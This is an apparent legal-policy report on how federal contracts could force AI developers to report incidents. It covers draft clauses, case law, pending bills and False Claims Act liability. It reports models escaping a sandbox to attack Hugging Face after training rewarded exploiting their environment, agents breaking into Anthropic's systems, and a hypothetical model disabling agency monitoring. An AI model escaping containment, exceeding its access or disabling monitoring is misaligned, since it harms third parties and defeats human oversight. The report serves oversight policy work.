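> (c) *Dangerous capability findings.* The Developer shall perform the tests in Attachment A. It shall report (1) any result that shows a model could materially help someone cause mass casualties or cripple critical infrastructure, or that leaves the Developer unable to rule this out; (2) any new weakness that a model finds in cryptography now in use; and (3) any decision to pause work, restrict access or strengthen safeguards because of a result from the tests in Attachment A.
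>
> (d) *Timing.* The reporting period starts when anyone responsible for the Developer's security, safety or testing has reasonable grounds to believe that (a), (b) or (c) applies. The first report is due within 72 hours under (a) or (b) and seven days under (c), but within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A full report is due 30 days after the first.
>
> (e) *Quarterly report.* Every three months the Developer shall describe the tests it performed, the effort it put into each, and all results, including those that revealed no danger. It shall also summarize attempted violations of test rules and failed attacks on its systems.
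>
> (f) *Models covered.* These duties apply to released and unreleased models.

Developers would probably object most to (a)(1). Customers routinely run AI agents on their own networks, and an agent that briefly opens the wrong internal system would technically qualify. The parties could exclude brief errors inside a customer's own network that expose nothing and that the customer already knows about.

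### Applying the wording to three events of 2026

The Hugging Face attack falls under (a)(1). The reporting period would have started in late May, when OpenAI's team saw models reaching the internet from a sandbox meant to prevent it. OpenAI's first report to the government would have been due about six or seven weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the breach. After the June 27 alert about agents moving around its network, OpenAI would have had to file another report or update the first.

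The May report could have been short. It would have named the models, stated that their normal safeguards were off, described how they were getting out, and noted whether the test was still running. The full report, due around the end of June, would have covered how OpenAI fixed the flaw and whether its training had encouraged the behavior. OpenAI later found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment when the proper tools failed.

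An official who received the May report might have been unconcerned, as the on-call staff were a month later. But someone at OpenAI would have had to write down that its models had escaped and were still running, and probably show it to a lawyer or a manager. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", according to The Next Web.

The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems is a harder test because the intruders had partial permission. Cathedral, a security startup, used AI agents to look for weaknesses under Anthropic's program for outside testers. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that in under 12 hours the agents found a way in through other companies' sales, personnel and IT software. They reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced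 models. Anthropic says they did not reach customer conversations, source code or model weights.

Without the sentence about testers in (b), Anthropic could have argued that it had authorized the access, even though it also accuses Cathedral of breaking the program's rules. That sentence makes the clause cover the intrusion, because Cathedral reached basic user account records and probably nonpublic information about models. However, a developer might invite fewer testers if their successes create paperwork. Limiting the sentence to live information reduces that risk, because the developer has nothing to report when a tester finds a way in and stops there.

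The reporting period would have started when Anthropic's monitoring flagged the activity, if staff then had reason to believe someone had got in. At the latest, it would have started when they cut off access the same day. Anthropic has not given the date. Chowdhary writes that Cathedral disclosed the exercise on October 26, while 凤凰网, relaying The Washington Post, reports that Cathedral had told Anthropic earlier in the month. This disagreement would not affect the deadline, which depends on what Anthropic's own staff knew.

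Anthropic's first report should have listed the systems and kinds of data that Cathedral reached, stated whether any accounts belonged to federal employees, and named the vulnerable software, because agencies may use it too. The two companies still disagree about how serious the intrusion was and whether Cathedral revealed everything it did, but Anthropic could have left that dispute for the full report. Anthropic told federal officials about the intrusion even without such a clause, though it is unclear how soon.

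The third event began as research. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to make public.

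The wording covers this under (c)(2) if the affected cryptography is in use, as the government's notices indicate. A general severity test might not have required a report. On December 2 three federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat, while a separate notice from the National Security Agency (NSA) that day described a significant one, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). If government notices can differ this much, a developer could honestly decide that a weakness was not severe enough to report.

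The words "now in use" exclude ordinary research from (c)(2). In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use, so (c)(2) would not have required a report.

For findings the companies kept private, the seven days would have started once a researcher had checked a model's work enough to have reasonable grounds to think the weakness was real. A model's unchecked claim would not have been enough, because models can produce convincing but wrong arguments. Each company would have filed separately. The first report should have named the affected cryptography, estimated what an attacker would need to exploit the weakness, and listed who had access to the finding. The companies should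 have withheld the attack method until the government had arranged a secure way to receive it.

The companies have declined to publish exact discovery timelines, so outsiders cannot tell whether "promptly" meant within seven days. Their voluntary reporting is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that they would report an embarrassing finding as quickly. A flaw in old mathematics is not the developer's fault, and discovering one is good publicity for its models' capabilities.

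## Finding the legal authority and a contract that reaches the developer

A disclosure clause needs a legal basis, which could be harder to establish for the sample wording because it covers models the government has never bought. An agency can easily justify asking about a product it bought. For example, a veterans' hospital that uses Gemini to summarize medical records could ask Google about a leak of those records. But an unreleased model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, and the victim was a private company. OpenAI could question what the attack had to do with an agency's chatbot subscription.

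The government can often show that incidents involving a developer's unreleased models are relevant to what agencies buy. Developers replace their models frequently, so an unreleased model may soon be the one an agency uses. A thief who copies a research model's weights may have defeated the same defenses that protect agencies' prompts. And if an internal model helps write the software that agencies buy, its mistakes can end up in that software.

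The connection is weaker for a dangerous capability finding that is unrelated to the agency's work. Courts give the government more freedom as a buyer than as a regulator, so a developer that didn't want to report such findings would argue that the government was acting as a regulator.

### Comparing the legal instruments

The government could impose a disclosure duty in five main ways. One is an executive order under the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, usually called the Procurement Act, which lets the president set purchasing policy.

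| Instrument | Reach | Time needed | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act of Congress | Can bind every developer, including those that sell nothing to the government | Unpredictable, often years | Lasts until Congress changes it |
| FAR rule | Most contracts across the government, once they contain the clause | Often about two years | Lasts until a new rule replaces it or Congress repeals it |
| Executive order under the Procurement Act | Directs agencies, which must then change their contracts | A day to sign, but about two years if it needs a FAR rule | The next president can revoke it |
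| Class deviation | The contracts of each agency that adopts it | Weeks to months | The agency can withdraw it at any time |
| Negotiated term | One vendor | Weeks to months | Lasts as long as the agreement, unless the parties remove it |

An executive order can take about two years to become a procurement rule. The FAR Council took almost 25 months to publish the final rule for President Obama's July 2014 order requiring contractors to disclose labor-law violations, and more than 22 months for President Biden's February 2022 order on union agreements in construction. Biden's 2021 order requiring contractors' staff to get COVID-19 vaccines moved much faster because agencies used class deviations, but courts blocked it within about three months.

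Class deviations carry their own legal risk, because federal law generally requires the government to seek public comment on purchasing policies that impose significant costs on contractors, unless the need is urgent. GSA reduced this risk by taking comments on its AI clause twice, and the clause still took effect less than eight months after the first draft.

Presidents often reverse each other's purchasing orders. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Project Labor Agreements and Executive Order 14063* (2026), in 1992 George H. W. Bush prohibited agencies from requiring union agreements on construction projects, and Bill Clinton revoked the ban a year later. George W. Bush then adopted a policy of neutrality, Obama encouraged the agreements, and Biden required them. White House memos are just as easy to reverse. The law firm Mintz (2024) warned that any future administration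 could repeal the budget office's AI policies, and in 2025 the Trump administration replaced the memo that addressed AI incidents.

An agency that wants reports in 2027 would therefore do best to start with a class deviation or a negotiated term. A statute would be much stronger, but an agency cannot count on Congress to pass one.

### What "economy and efficiency" requires

The Procurement Act is meant to give the government an "economical and efficient" purchasing system. It lets the president issue policies that he "considers necessary" to carry out the Act, provided they are consistent with it. Most of the litigation concerns how closely an order issued under the Act must serve economy and efficiency.

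The leading case, *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), arose from President Carter's effort to curb inflation. In November 1978 he ordered a White House council to set voluntary wage and price standards for the whole economy, and companies had to comply with them to win large federal contracts. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the program, reasoning that contractors who held down their prices would save the government money, even if the government sometimes had to pass over a lower bidder. The test, as quoted in The Government Contractor's *How Presidential Power Over Procurement Can Be a Vehicle for Social Change* (2022), is whether there is a "sufficiently close nexus" between the program and the goals of economy and efficiency in procurement.

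Even with a close nexus, an order is invalid if it conflicts with another law. In March 1995 President Clinton directed agencies not to contract with employers that permanently replaced lawful strikers. The Justice Department's *Authority to Issue Executive Order on Government Procurement* (1995) defended the order, citing his finding that it would promote economy and efficiency. The same appeals court struck it down in *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996) because federal labor law allowed employers to hire permanent replacements.

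AI developers have no comparable federal statute to invoke yet. If Congress passed an AI reporting law with its own list of incidents, developers could argue that a contract term requiring them to report more conflicts with it. Congress could prevent that argument by stating in the law that agencies may still require more reports from their vendors.

Courts became more skeptical of broad uses of the Procurement Act after Biden's vaccine order. Three federal appeals courts held that the order exceeded his authority under the act, according to the law firm Wiley's newsletter article *Navigating a New Judicial Landscape*. One of them, the Sixth Circuit, reasoned that a broad reading of the act would give the president transformative power over the economy without clear permission from Congress, according to the law review article *The Common Law Powers of the Presidency*. A developer could make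 the same argument against an order that used chatbot contracts to supervise all frontier AI research.

The appeals courts then split over Biden's $15 minimum wage for contractors. The Tenth Circuit upheld it in 2024, and the Ninth Circuit ruled against it later that year. The Fifth Circuit, which had rejected the vaccine order, upheld the wage order in 2025. President Trump revoked the wage order that March. The Supreme Court has not settled how far the Procurement Act extends.

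The most recent major ruling favors presidents. In *Associated Builders and Contractors Florida First Coast Chapter v. General Services Administration*, Pryor (2026) wrote for the Eleventh Circuit that challengers were unlikely to defeat Biden's order on union agreements. He noted that a related law lets agencies put restrictive conditions in solicitations when they need them. In his view, a president can carry out the Procurement Act by telling agencies which conditions to include, without Congress having to approve each kind in advance.

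The builders also argued that the order needed clear authorization from Congress under the major questions doctrine, which courts apply to extraordinary claims of regulatory power. Pryor replied that the president was acting as a buyer. He also held that the Eleventh Circuit's own vaccine decision set no binding interpretation of the Act, because the two judges in the majority had not agreed on their reasoning.

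The ruling helps support a disclosure clause, but it has limits. The court was reviewing a request for a preliminary injunction. The order also concerned work on the government's own building sites, and the court stressed its close connection to managing labor. Judge Nancy Abudu wrote separately that the analysis of presidential power should apply only to the record and arguments in this case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Wins 11th Cir. Case Defending Biden Project Labor Rule* (2026). In June, the builders asked the full court to rehear the case.

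Biden's union contracting order survived partly because it let senior officials make exceptions, including when a union agreement would not promote efficiency or would sharply reduce the number of bidders. An AI order should have similar exceptions, and agencies should use them. Bloomberg Government's *Biden Union Contracting Order Suffers Legal Setbacks But Endures* describes how contractors have challenged union requirements on individual projects in the Court of Federal Claims, so even if an order is lawful, an agency may have to defend how it uses it.

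Any of these courts would probably accept a duty to report problems with the agency's own model, or thefts from systems that the model shares with others. For unreleased models, the result may depend on the court and on how well the government has explained its need. "We may receive this model within months" is a much better explanation than "AI is dangerous". A drafter should also put each duty in its own paragraph and state that it stands on its own, so that a court can strike down one without the others.

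### The order that made contractors disclose labor violations

The closest precedent for a broad disclosure clause went badly for the government. Obama's 2014 Fair Pay and Safe Workplaces order required bidders on contracts worth more than $500,000 to disclose whether they had violated any of 14 federal labor laws and executive orders, or equivalent state laws, in the previous three years. Contractors had to update their disclosures every six months, and large subcontractors had similar duties.

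The order counted "administrative merits determinations" as violations, such as a citation or complaint issued by an agency's staff that no judge had reviewed. A company had to disclose one even if it was contesting the allegation or the allegation arose from private work. The disclosures would go into a public database. Contracting officers, advised by new labor compliance advisors, would use them to judge whether a company had enough integrity to receive the contract.

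The FAR rule was due to take effect on October 25, 2016. Trade associations for builders and security companies sued, and on October 24 Judge Crone of the federal district court in Texas blocked the rule's disclosure requirements nationwide (*Associated Builders and Contractors of Southeast Texas v. Rung*, 2016). Crone also blocked the rule's limits on arbitration agreements, but let the government proceed with a requirement to give workers clearer pay statements.

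Her first reason was that the president and the agencies had probably exceeded their authority. Congress had already specified who could find a violation of each labor law and what the penalty would be. Where it allowed the government to debar contractors, it required a final decision first. She relied on a 1986 case in which the Supreme Court stopped Wisconsin from refusing to buy from repeat violators of federal labor law. The Court treated Wisconsin's policy as regulation because it punished companies for conduct unrelated to their work for the state.

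Crone also found a likely violation of due process, because a company could lose a contract over an allegation before it had a hearing. She noted that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission issued more than 3,000 findings of reasonable cause a year but took only about 150 such cases to court. Many of the allegations were probably correct, however, since the government's figures showed that labor board complaints succeeded 88% of the time before the board and its judges in fiscal year 2015.

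The government had also offered little evidence that the disclosures would help it buy better services. It estimated that the rule would cost $474 million in the first year and $424 million in the second, but could not quantify any benefit. The studies it cited mostly examined severe violations that had already led to penalties. None showed that companies facing unproven allegations did worse work on federal contracts.

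Congress ended the dispute before an appeals court could rule on the injunction. It repealed the FAR rule under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress cancel recent regulations by a simple majority vote. President Trump signed the repeal on March 27, 2017, seven months after the rule was published. The Act also bars agencies from reissuing a repealed rule in "substantially the same" form unless a later law authorizes it, but a rule about AI incidents is different enough that this bar should not apply.

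Crone's decision is a preliminary ruling by one district judge, and it is hard to reconcile with the Eleventh Circuit's later deference to the president. But developers' lawyers would cite it, because an AI disclosure clause would have some of the same features. It would cover private work, require reports before anyone had established all the facts, and offer benefits that are hard to measure in dollars.

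The drafter can avoid the order's other problems. A developer would report what it had observed about its own models, not accusations from others. The clause could prohibit officials from disqualifying a company solely because of a report, which would answer much of the due process objection. The clause should also cost far less because it would apply to only a handful of developers. The government should still gather evidence of the benefits in advance, such as how much earlier a customer could have responded to the incidents of 2026.

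### Whether a required report is compelled speech

Crone also held that the labor disclosures probably violated the First Amendment, which protects a right not to speak. She relied mainly on a case about a securities rule that made companies disclose whether their products contained minerals from war zones. An appeals court had rejected part of that rule because it forced companies to stigmatize themselves in public. Crone thought the labor rule did the same, since it required companies to announce violations they might not have committed.

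Under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, the government cannot deny someone a benefit for exercising a constitutional right, even if it had no duty to offer the benefit. A contract term can therefore be unconstitutional even though nobody has to sell to the government. The Supreme Court applied this doctrine in 2013 to groups that received federal money to fight AIDS abroad. Congress had required them to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court held that the government may decide what its money pays for, but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside the funded program.

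That distinction makes a requirement to report on unreleased models harder to defend than one covering only the models the agency uses. The government would have to show that information about an unreleased model is part of what it is buying, for example because the contract entitles it to future versions.

A better reply is that the clause asks for facts. Courts allow the government to require businesses to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about their products. A report that a model entered another company's server on May 28 is factual, even if embarrassing, whereas a statement that the model is dangerous is closer to an opinion, and developers disagree about where the danger begins. A drafter can reduce the risk by asking for test scores, test conditions and the developer's response, without making the developer describe its model as dangerous.

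The government can also point out that it has more freedom when it buys than when it regulates. The Eleventh Circuit relied on this principle in rejecting the builders' First Amendment claim. But the builders argued that the order forced them to associate with unions, not that it compelled speech, so the decision supports the government only indirectly.

Keeping the reports confidential may be the strongest reply to the First Amendment objection. Much of the harm that concerned Crone came from publication, because a company could lose customers before it had cleared its name. Defense contractors must already report cyberattacks, without making a public statement, and many contractors must report their own suspected fraud to inspectors general. Courts have not treated either duty as a First Amendment violation.

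But confidentiality does not make every demand for information lawful. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities give the state the names of their major donors, even though the state promised to keep them private. California had rarely used the lists to investigate fraud and had accidentally published some of them. The case is a poor match for AI incidents because donor lists reveal people's political associations and server logs usually do not. Still, a reporting requirement would be easier to challenge if the agency never read the reports or leaked them.

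Requiring developers to publish their reports would add legal risk without giving the buyer any more information. The clause would also have to avoid the public database that the labor order used because, as Crone noted, the law that created the database covers only final decisions connected with federal awards. If lawmakers want the public to see AI incident reports, they should provide for that in a statute.

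Disclosure rules also cause political suspicion. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Impose Requirements on Federal Contractors* discusses an order the Obama administration drafted in 2011 that would have required contractors to disclose their political spending. Critics feared that officials would use the information to reward friends and punish opponents, and Obama never issued the order. Developers would have less reason to fear similar treatment under an AI clause limited to specified events and test results.

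### Bills in Congress

Congress has come close to requiring AI incident reports in federal contracts only once. Senators Gary Peters and Thom Tillis introduced the *PREPARED for AI Act* (U.S. Senate, 2024) in June 2024. The bill would have prohibited agencies from obtaining AI for a "high risk use case" unless the contract required the vendor to notify the agency of any adverse incident, explain the cause and provide the related data. The agency could also have suspended its use of the AI if the risks became unacceptable.

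The bill defined an adverse incident broadly, to include death, damage to health, material damage to property, the failure of an agency's mission and the wrongful denial of a benefit. But an incident had to lead to harm, so a theft of model weights or an alarming test result would not have counted on its own. A Senate committee approved the bill, which reached the Senate calendar on December 16, 2024, according to FastDemocracy's *PREPARED for AI Act*. It expired when that Congress ended the next month.

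More recent bills mostly regulate developers directly. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers of designated models to report certain dangerous behavior and security failures to the Commerce Department within seven days. PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act* says penalties could reach $2 million per violation, with each day counting separately, and the reports would be exempt from public disclosure. Moran believes a separate reporting bill could pass more easily than a broad AI law, according to PYMNTS.

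The FRONTIER Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, is much broader. According to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), developers would have to report critical safety incidents to a new Commerce Department official, and large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from their models. The second duty could cover some dangerous capability findings. The bill would prevent states from imposing new duties about such risks, but agencies could presumably still ask for more in their contracts, since a federal contract term is not a state law.

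The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, takes another approach. The bill would make incident reports voluntary but give the National Security Agency access to frontier models, including their weights, at least 21 days before release. The government could then look for dangerous capabilities itself. A company that did not comply would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day. But a developer that used a model only internally would never have to provide it, because the deadline depends on a release date.

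A proposal in the House's 2027 defense bill is more closely tied to procurement. It would create a Defense Department program for reporting incidents in which AI causes or could foreseeably cause unintended harm, or operates outside approved guardrails. Contractors and subcontractors at any tier could make protected reports. Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) notes that the draft did not make clear who would have to report. The draft also protected people only from punishment based on "that report alone", much as the defense cyber clause does.

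| Bill | Who would report | Recipient | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| PREPARED for AI Act | Vendors of AI for high-risk federal uses | The buying agency | Expired in January 2025 |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Developers of designated models | Commerce Department | Introduced, as of August 3, 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers | Commerce Department | Introduced, as of August 3, 2026 |
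| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies covered by new rules, within 15 days | Homeland Security Department | Introduced, as of August 3, 2026 |
| Secure A.I. Development Act | Anyone who volunteers | National Institute of Standards and Technology | Introduced in July 2026 |
| House defense bill proposal | Defense staff and contractors, though it may not require them to | Defense Department | Subcommittee draft, as of June 2, 2026 |

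Any of these bills that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. If Congress does pass a law that sends incident reports to the Commerce Department, agencies would still need a way to get the reports about models they use.

### Limits on clauses for commercial products

Most AI models are commercial products, which the government tries to buy on ordinary commercial terms. Under the traditional FAR rule, a contracting officer can add a clause only if it implements a law or executive order, or is consistent with customary commercial practice. Any other clause needs a waiver. An executive order would therefore help a contracting officer add a disclosure clause, even before the FAR Council writes a standard version.

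Without an order, the agency would have to show that the reports are customary. That should be easy for breaches of customer data, since software companies routinely promise to tell business customers about them. It would be much harder for findings of dangerous capabilities, because no ordinary business customer receives the results of a developer's internal tests for weapons capabilities. The agency could still argue that practice is changing, since developers already give outside testers access to their models and must report some incidents to California.

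The rewrite of the FAR will probably make new clauses harder to add. Its stated aim is to keep only requirements that are set by statute or otherwise essential to sound purchasing, according to Hogan Lovells' *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026). The June proposals would exempt commercial purchases from several existing reporting clauses. They would also create a "sunset" process for retiring regulations, so even if a new FAR rule were adopted, it might not be permanent. A second set of proposals in September would further reduce requirements for commercial products, as Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* explains. Comments closed on October 19, and the council has given no date for final rules.

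Yet the same rewrite keeps reporting duties that the council considers important for security. The June proposals would set a standard deadline of 72 hours from discovery for some supply-chain reports. This suggests the council would be more receptive to an AI clause framed as protection for federal systems than to one framed as oversight of the AI industry.

The supply-chain rules in the June proposals require a company to make a "reasonable inquiry" but not to gather information outside its possession. If an AI clause copied that standard, a reseller could meet it without asking the developer anything.

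### Reaching a developer that is not the contractor

A FAR clause would not automatically apply to the Pentagon's other transaction agreements with developers. The president could order the department to negotiate a disclosure term into each agreement, or Congress could require one. The PREPARED for AI Act would have required one for high-risk uses, since it covered AI obtained through "other transactions" as well as ordinary contracts.

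The FAR's limits on commercial products also don't apply to these agreements, so the department can ask for any terms the developer will accept. The department has the most leverage when it wants to extend an agreement or expand a prototype into regular use. OpenAI's agreement runs until June 2027, which is a natural time to raise incident disclosure.

Civilian agencies more often have the opposite problem. Their contracts can contain a standard clause, but the other party is a reseller or cloud company rather than the developer. The PREPARED for AI Act, for example, placed the duty to report incidents on the "deployer", meaning the company that operates or provides the AI. If Carahsoft sold an agency access to Claude, it might have been the deployer, and Anthropic might have had no duty to report. The bill did require "any relevant developers" to supply documents and keep government data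 separate, so it could have extended the reporting duty to them too.

Even with a flow-down clause, the government usually cannot enforce a subcontract it did not sign. The reseller's contract with the developer could solve this by naming the government as a beneficiary that can enforce the disclosure terms. This would work best when a reseller and a developer are negotiating a new contract. A small integrator that rents a model on standard online terms has little chance of getting the developer to change those terms.

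A short agreement between the government and the developer would be more reliable. GSA could require one before it lists a model, whichever company handles the sale. The developer would promise to report specified events and findings, and in return GSA would let resellers offer the developer's model to agencies. One agreement could cover every reseller and every order, so the developer would not have to negotiate the same duty dozens of times.

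Cloud marketplaces need a slightly different approach, because an agency's cloud contract may cover hundreds of services unrelated to AI. The agency controls which models its staff can use through its cloud account, so it could allow only those whose developers have signed the disclosure agreement and leave the cloud contract unchanged. Rewriting the whole contract to obtain reports about one model would be slow, and Amazon or Microsoft might refuse. Like other conditions that restrict competition, the signing requirement would need a documented reason and a process for exceptions.

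Open-weight models would need such an exception, because an agency can run one without a contract with its developer. The agency could require the company that hosts or maintains the model to report what it discovers, but the agency would have to test for dangerous capabilities itself.

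## Making concealment punishable under the False Claims Act

A developer that signs a disclosure clause and then fails to file a required report has broken its contract. The agency can stop buying, withhold money if the contract allows it, or sue for its losses, all without proving that anyone lied. Those remedies may not worry a developer much, especially if the agency depends on its model. The False Claims Act can cost a company far more, but the government has to prove fraud. It must show that there was a claim for payment, that the claim was false, that the company knew this, and that the falsehood was material, meaning it mattered to the decision to pay.

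The government recovered more than $6.8 billion under the Act in fiscal year 2025, a record, according to Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Announces Highest-Ever Annual False Claims Act Recoveries* (2026). Health care accounted for over $5.7 billion of that (Blank Rome, *DOJ Announces Record-Breaking False Claims Act Recoveries in FY 2025*). Much of the law that would apply to AI developers therefore comes from disputes over medical bills.

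The earlier example of a model that disables an agency's monitoring software illustrates how the elements combine. The developer's head of security hides the March incident, and the company bills as usual in April and May.

### Claim: what the developer billed

The April and May invoices are claims, because the Act covers requests to the government for money. It also covers a company that "causes" someone else to present a false claim. A developer that sells through Carahsoft could therefore be liable for invoices that Carahsoft sends in good faith.

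If the government pays in advance, a False Claims Act case can fail because the developer requested payment before it had an incident to conceal. If the developer provides a free pilot, it makes no claim for payment.

The government can get around this if the developer lied to win the contract. In a 1943 case, contractors who had rigged their bids violated the Act because the government would not have paid them had it known about the rigging. If a developer hid an earlier incident when the agency asked about it before the award, the government could make the same argument about every later invoice. An agency that pays in advance should therefore ask about past incidents before it signs.

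### Falsity: half-truths and broken promises

In the simplest false claim, a company signs a statement of compliance, or express certification, that is untrue. Under the theory of implied certification, it can also commit fraud by sending a bill that leaves out its violations.

The leading case on implied certification is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Universal Health Servs. v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016). Yarushka Rivera, a Massachusetts teenager on Medicaid, died of a seizure in 2009 after treatment at a mental health clinic. Her parents learned that only one of the five professionals who had treated her there was properly licensed. The clinic had billed Medicaid under codes for services such as individual therapy, and some staff had obtained identification numbers for jobs they were not qualified to do.

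The Court held unanimously that such bills could be fraudulent half-truths, since anyone reading them would assume that the clinic met basic staffing rules. It said implied certification can create liability at least where the bill makes specific representations about the goods or services and the company's silence about its violations makes those representations misleading. The Court did not decide whether every bill implies that the company is entitled to payment.

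That leaves room for argument over an AI invoice. A line reading "1.2 billion tokens, April" is accurate, and the developer would say that it makes no representation about safety. The government would reply that the invoice refers to a service that the order describes as running under the agency's monitoring. The government's case would be stronger if the invoice itself described the service that way, and the agency can use the contract to require that wording on invoices.

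A disclosure clause may also help answer the clinic owner's argument that silence is fraud only when a company has a special duty to speak, and that government contractors have no such duty. The Court found it unnecessary to decide the point. A developer that has signed a disclosure clause clearly has some duty to speak, though a court might treat it as an ordinary contractual duty rather than a special one.

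The clause would not count as an express certification by itself, because "the Developer shall report" is a promise. In April 2026, the Sixth Circuit ruled that a promise of future compliance could not support a claim of false certification, according to Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). In that case, Detroit had certified that it "agrees to comply" with federal requirements for its transit services for disabled people, but its contractor's performance reports used a 40-minute pickup window instead of the required 30 minutes.

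Executive Order 14398, which President Trump signed in March 2026, may have this weakness. As Gibson Dunn describes it, contractors must certify that they "will not" engage in certain diversity practices. An AI certification should instead cover what the developer has already done.

### Knowledge: what the company believed

The Act defines "knowingly" to include actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. The government does not have to prove that the company specifically intended to defraud it.

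Developers will often say that they read the clause differently. The pharmacy chains SuperValu and Safeway used that defense when relators accused them of overcharging Medicare and Medicaid, which often capped payments at a pharmacy's "usual and customary" price. The chains reported their full prices although they had offered many customers discounts. There was evidence that they believed the discounted prices were the usual ones and tried to keep officials from finding out. The lower courts ruled for the chains anyway, because a reasonable person could have read the phrase the way they claimed to.

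The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc.* (2023). The test is what the company believed when it submitted the claim, so it can still defend itself by showing that it made an honest mistake, but not by offering an interpretation its lawyers thought of later. If the head of security wrote in March that "this counts, but nobody will find out", the company could not escape liability by arguing in court that "disable" might mean "permanently disable".

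A company's lobbying can also become evidence of what it knew. A drug manufacturer wrote to Medicaid officials asking them to change a pricing rule so that it would not have to combine certain discounts, and they declined. According to Gibson Dunn, the Fourth Circuit held in 2026 that the letter and the officials' later guidance supported an inference that the company knew its prices might be false. Similarly, if a developer asked GSA to exempt unreleased models from a disclosure clause and GSA refused, the developer would struggle to claim afterward that it thought those models were exempt.

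The harder problem is that knowledge is spread across a large company. A researcher may know what the model did, a contracts manager may know what the clause requires, and a billing clerk may know neither. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled in a case against the contractor SAIC that the government could not prove knowledge by adding together innocent facts known to different employees.

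Under the sample disclosure wording, a safety researcher's reasonable belief is enough to start the reporting period, so the company can breach the contract without committing fraud. To prove fraud, the government would need evidence that someone connected the incident with the duty to report it, or deliberately avoided making that connection.

### Materiality: whether the agency would have cared

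Under the Act, something is material if it has "a natural tendency to influence" payment or could influence it. The U.S. Supreme Court called this standard demanding in *Escobar* and gave two examples. A contractor that sells the government guns should know that they have to shoot, even if that requirement isn't written down. But a health care provider that ignores a contract term requiring American-made staplers has not necessarily committed fraud, even if the term entitles the government to refuse payment.

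If a model disables monitoring on the agency's own network, that fact is likely to be material to the agency's decision to pay. A finding that the same model could help someone make a pathogen may be immaterial to an agency that uses it only to draft letters. The Department of Homeland Security could more easily show that it would have acted on the finding.

Calling reporting a condition of payment in the contract helps only a little, because a court will consider that label but will also look at how the government behaves. Evidence that the developer knew agencies consistently refuse to pay over the same violation would support the government's case. If officials pay a claim in full when they actually know of the violation, the Supreme Court considers that "very strong evidence" that the requirement was not material.

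Suppose the agency learns in June about the March incident and keeps paying in full. The developer will argue that the agency would have paid the April and May invoices even if it had known about the incident. The agency may have good reasons to keep paying. Its staff may need the model, for example, and the developer may have fixed the fault. The agency should record those reasons and any restrictions it imposed, and reserve its right to recover money. These steps don't guarantee that a court will find the incident material.

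A developer's lawyer could cite two GSA agreements to show that AI incidents do not stop the government from buying. GSA announced a new agreement with OpenAI in September 2026, about two months after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. It announced a new agreement with Anthropic in October, after Anthropic had revealed three break-ins by its models. The government could answer that it knew about the incidents when it made these deals, and that it would treat a company differently if it hid one.

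If agencies stop paying every developer that reports an incident, they can easily prove that incidents are material, but developers will be afraid to report. Always continuing to pay may encourage reporting, but it makes concealment harder to punish. An agency can reduce this conflict by paying developers that report incidents on time, unless the incident itself justifies stopping, and withholding payment from those with overdue reports. It would have to do this consistently for the policy to count as evidence of materiality.

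### Why a missed report creates no debt

The Act also punishes a company that knowingly conceals or improperly avoids an "obligation" to pay the government. Lawyers call this a reverse false claim because the company keeps money it owes instead of asking for money it hasn't earned. This theory is attractive for AI disclosure because it doesn't require an invoice, but courts have rejected it in cases about missed safety reports.

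In the Fifth Circuit case *United States ex rel. Simoneaux v. E.I. duPont de Nemours & Company* (2016), former employee Jeffrey Simoneaux alleged that the chemical company DuPont had not told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) about leaks of two sulfur gases. The reporting law allowed a penalty of up to $37,500 a day, and Simoneaux argued that DuPont owed the penalty from the moment it failed to report.

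The court disagreed because the EPA had not assessed a penalty and could have chosen not to. Until it assessed one, DuPont had a duty to obey the law but no established duty to pay. The federal government supported DuPont on this point. The court noted that under Simoneaux's theory, anyone who saw a person roller-skating illegally at the National Institutes of Health could sue the skater for triple the fine.

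Another relator tried to avoid this problem by arguing that the missing information was government property. It accused four chemical manufacturers of failing to give the EPA information about health risks. According to Jones Day (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington accepted that information can be property but held that the government had only a regulatory interest in this information. The court reasoned that the EPA wanted it in order to regulate chemicals, not for its own economic benefit.

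A contract could change the analysis because the Act defines an obligation to include established duties that arise from contracts. Gibson Dunn reports that in March 2026 a jury returned a $15 million verdict against the contractor Fluor, which relators had accused of avoiding a contractual duty to pay for lost government property.

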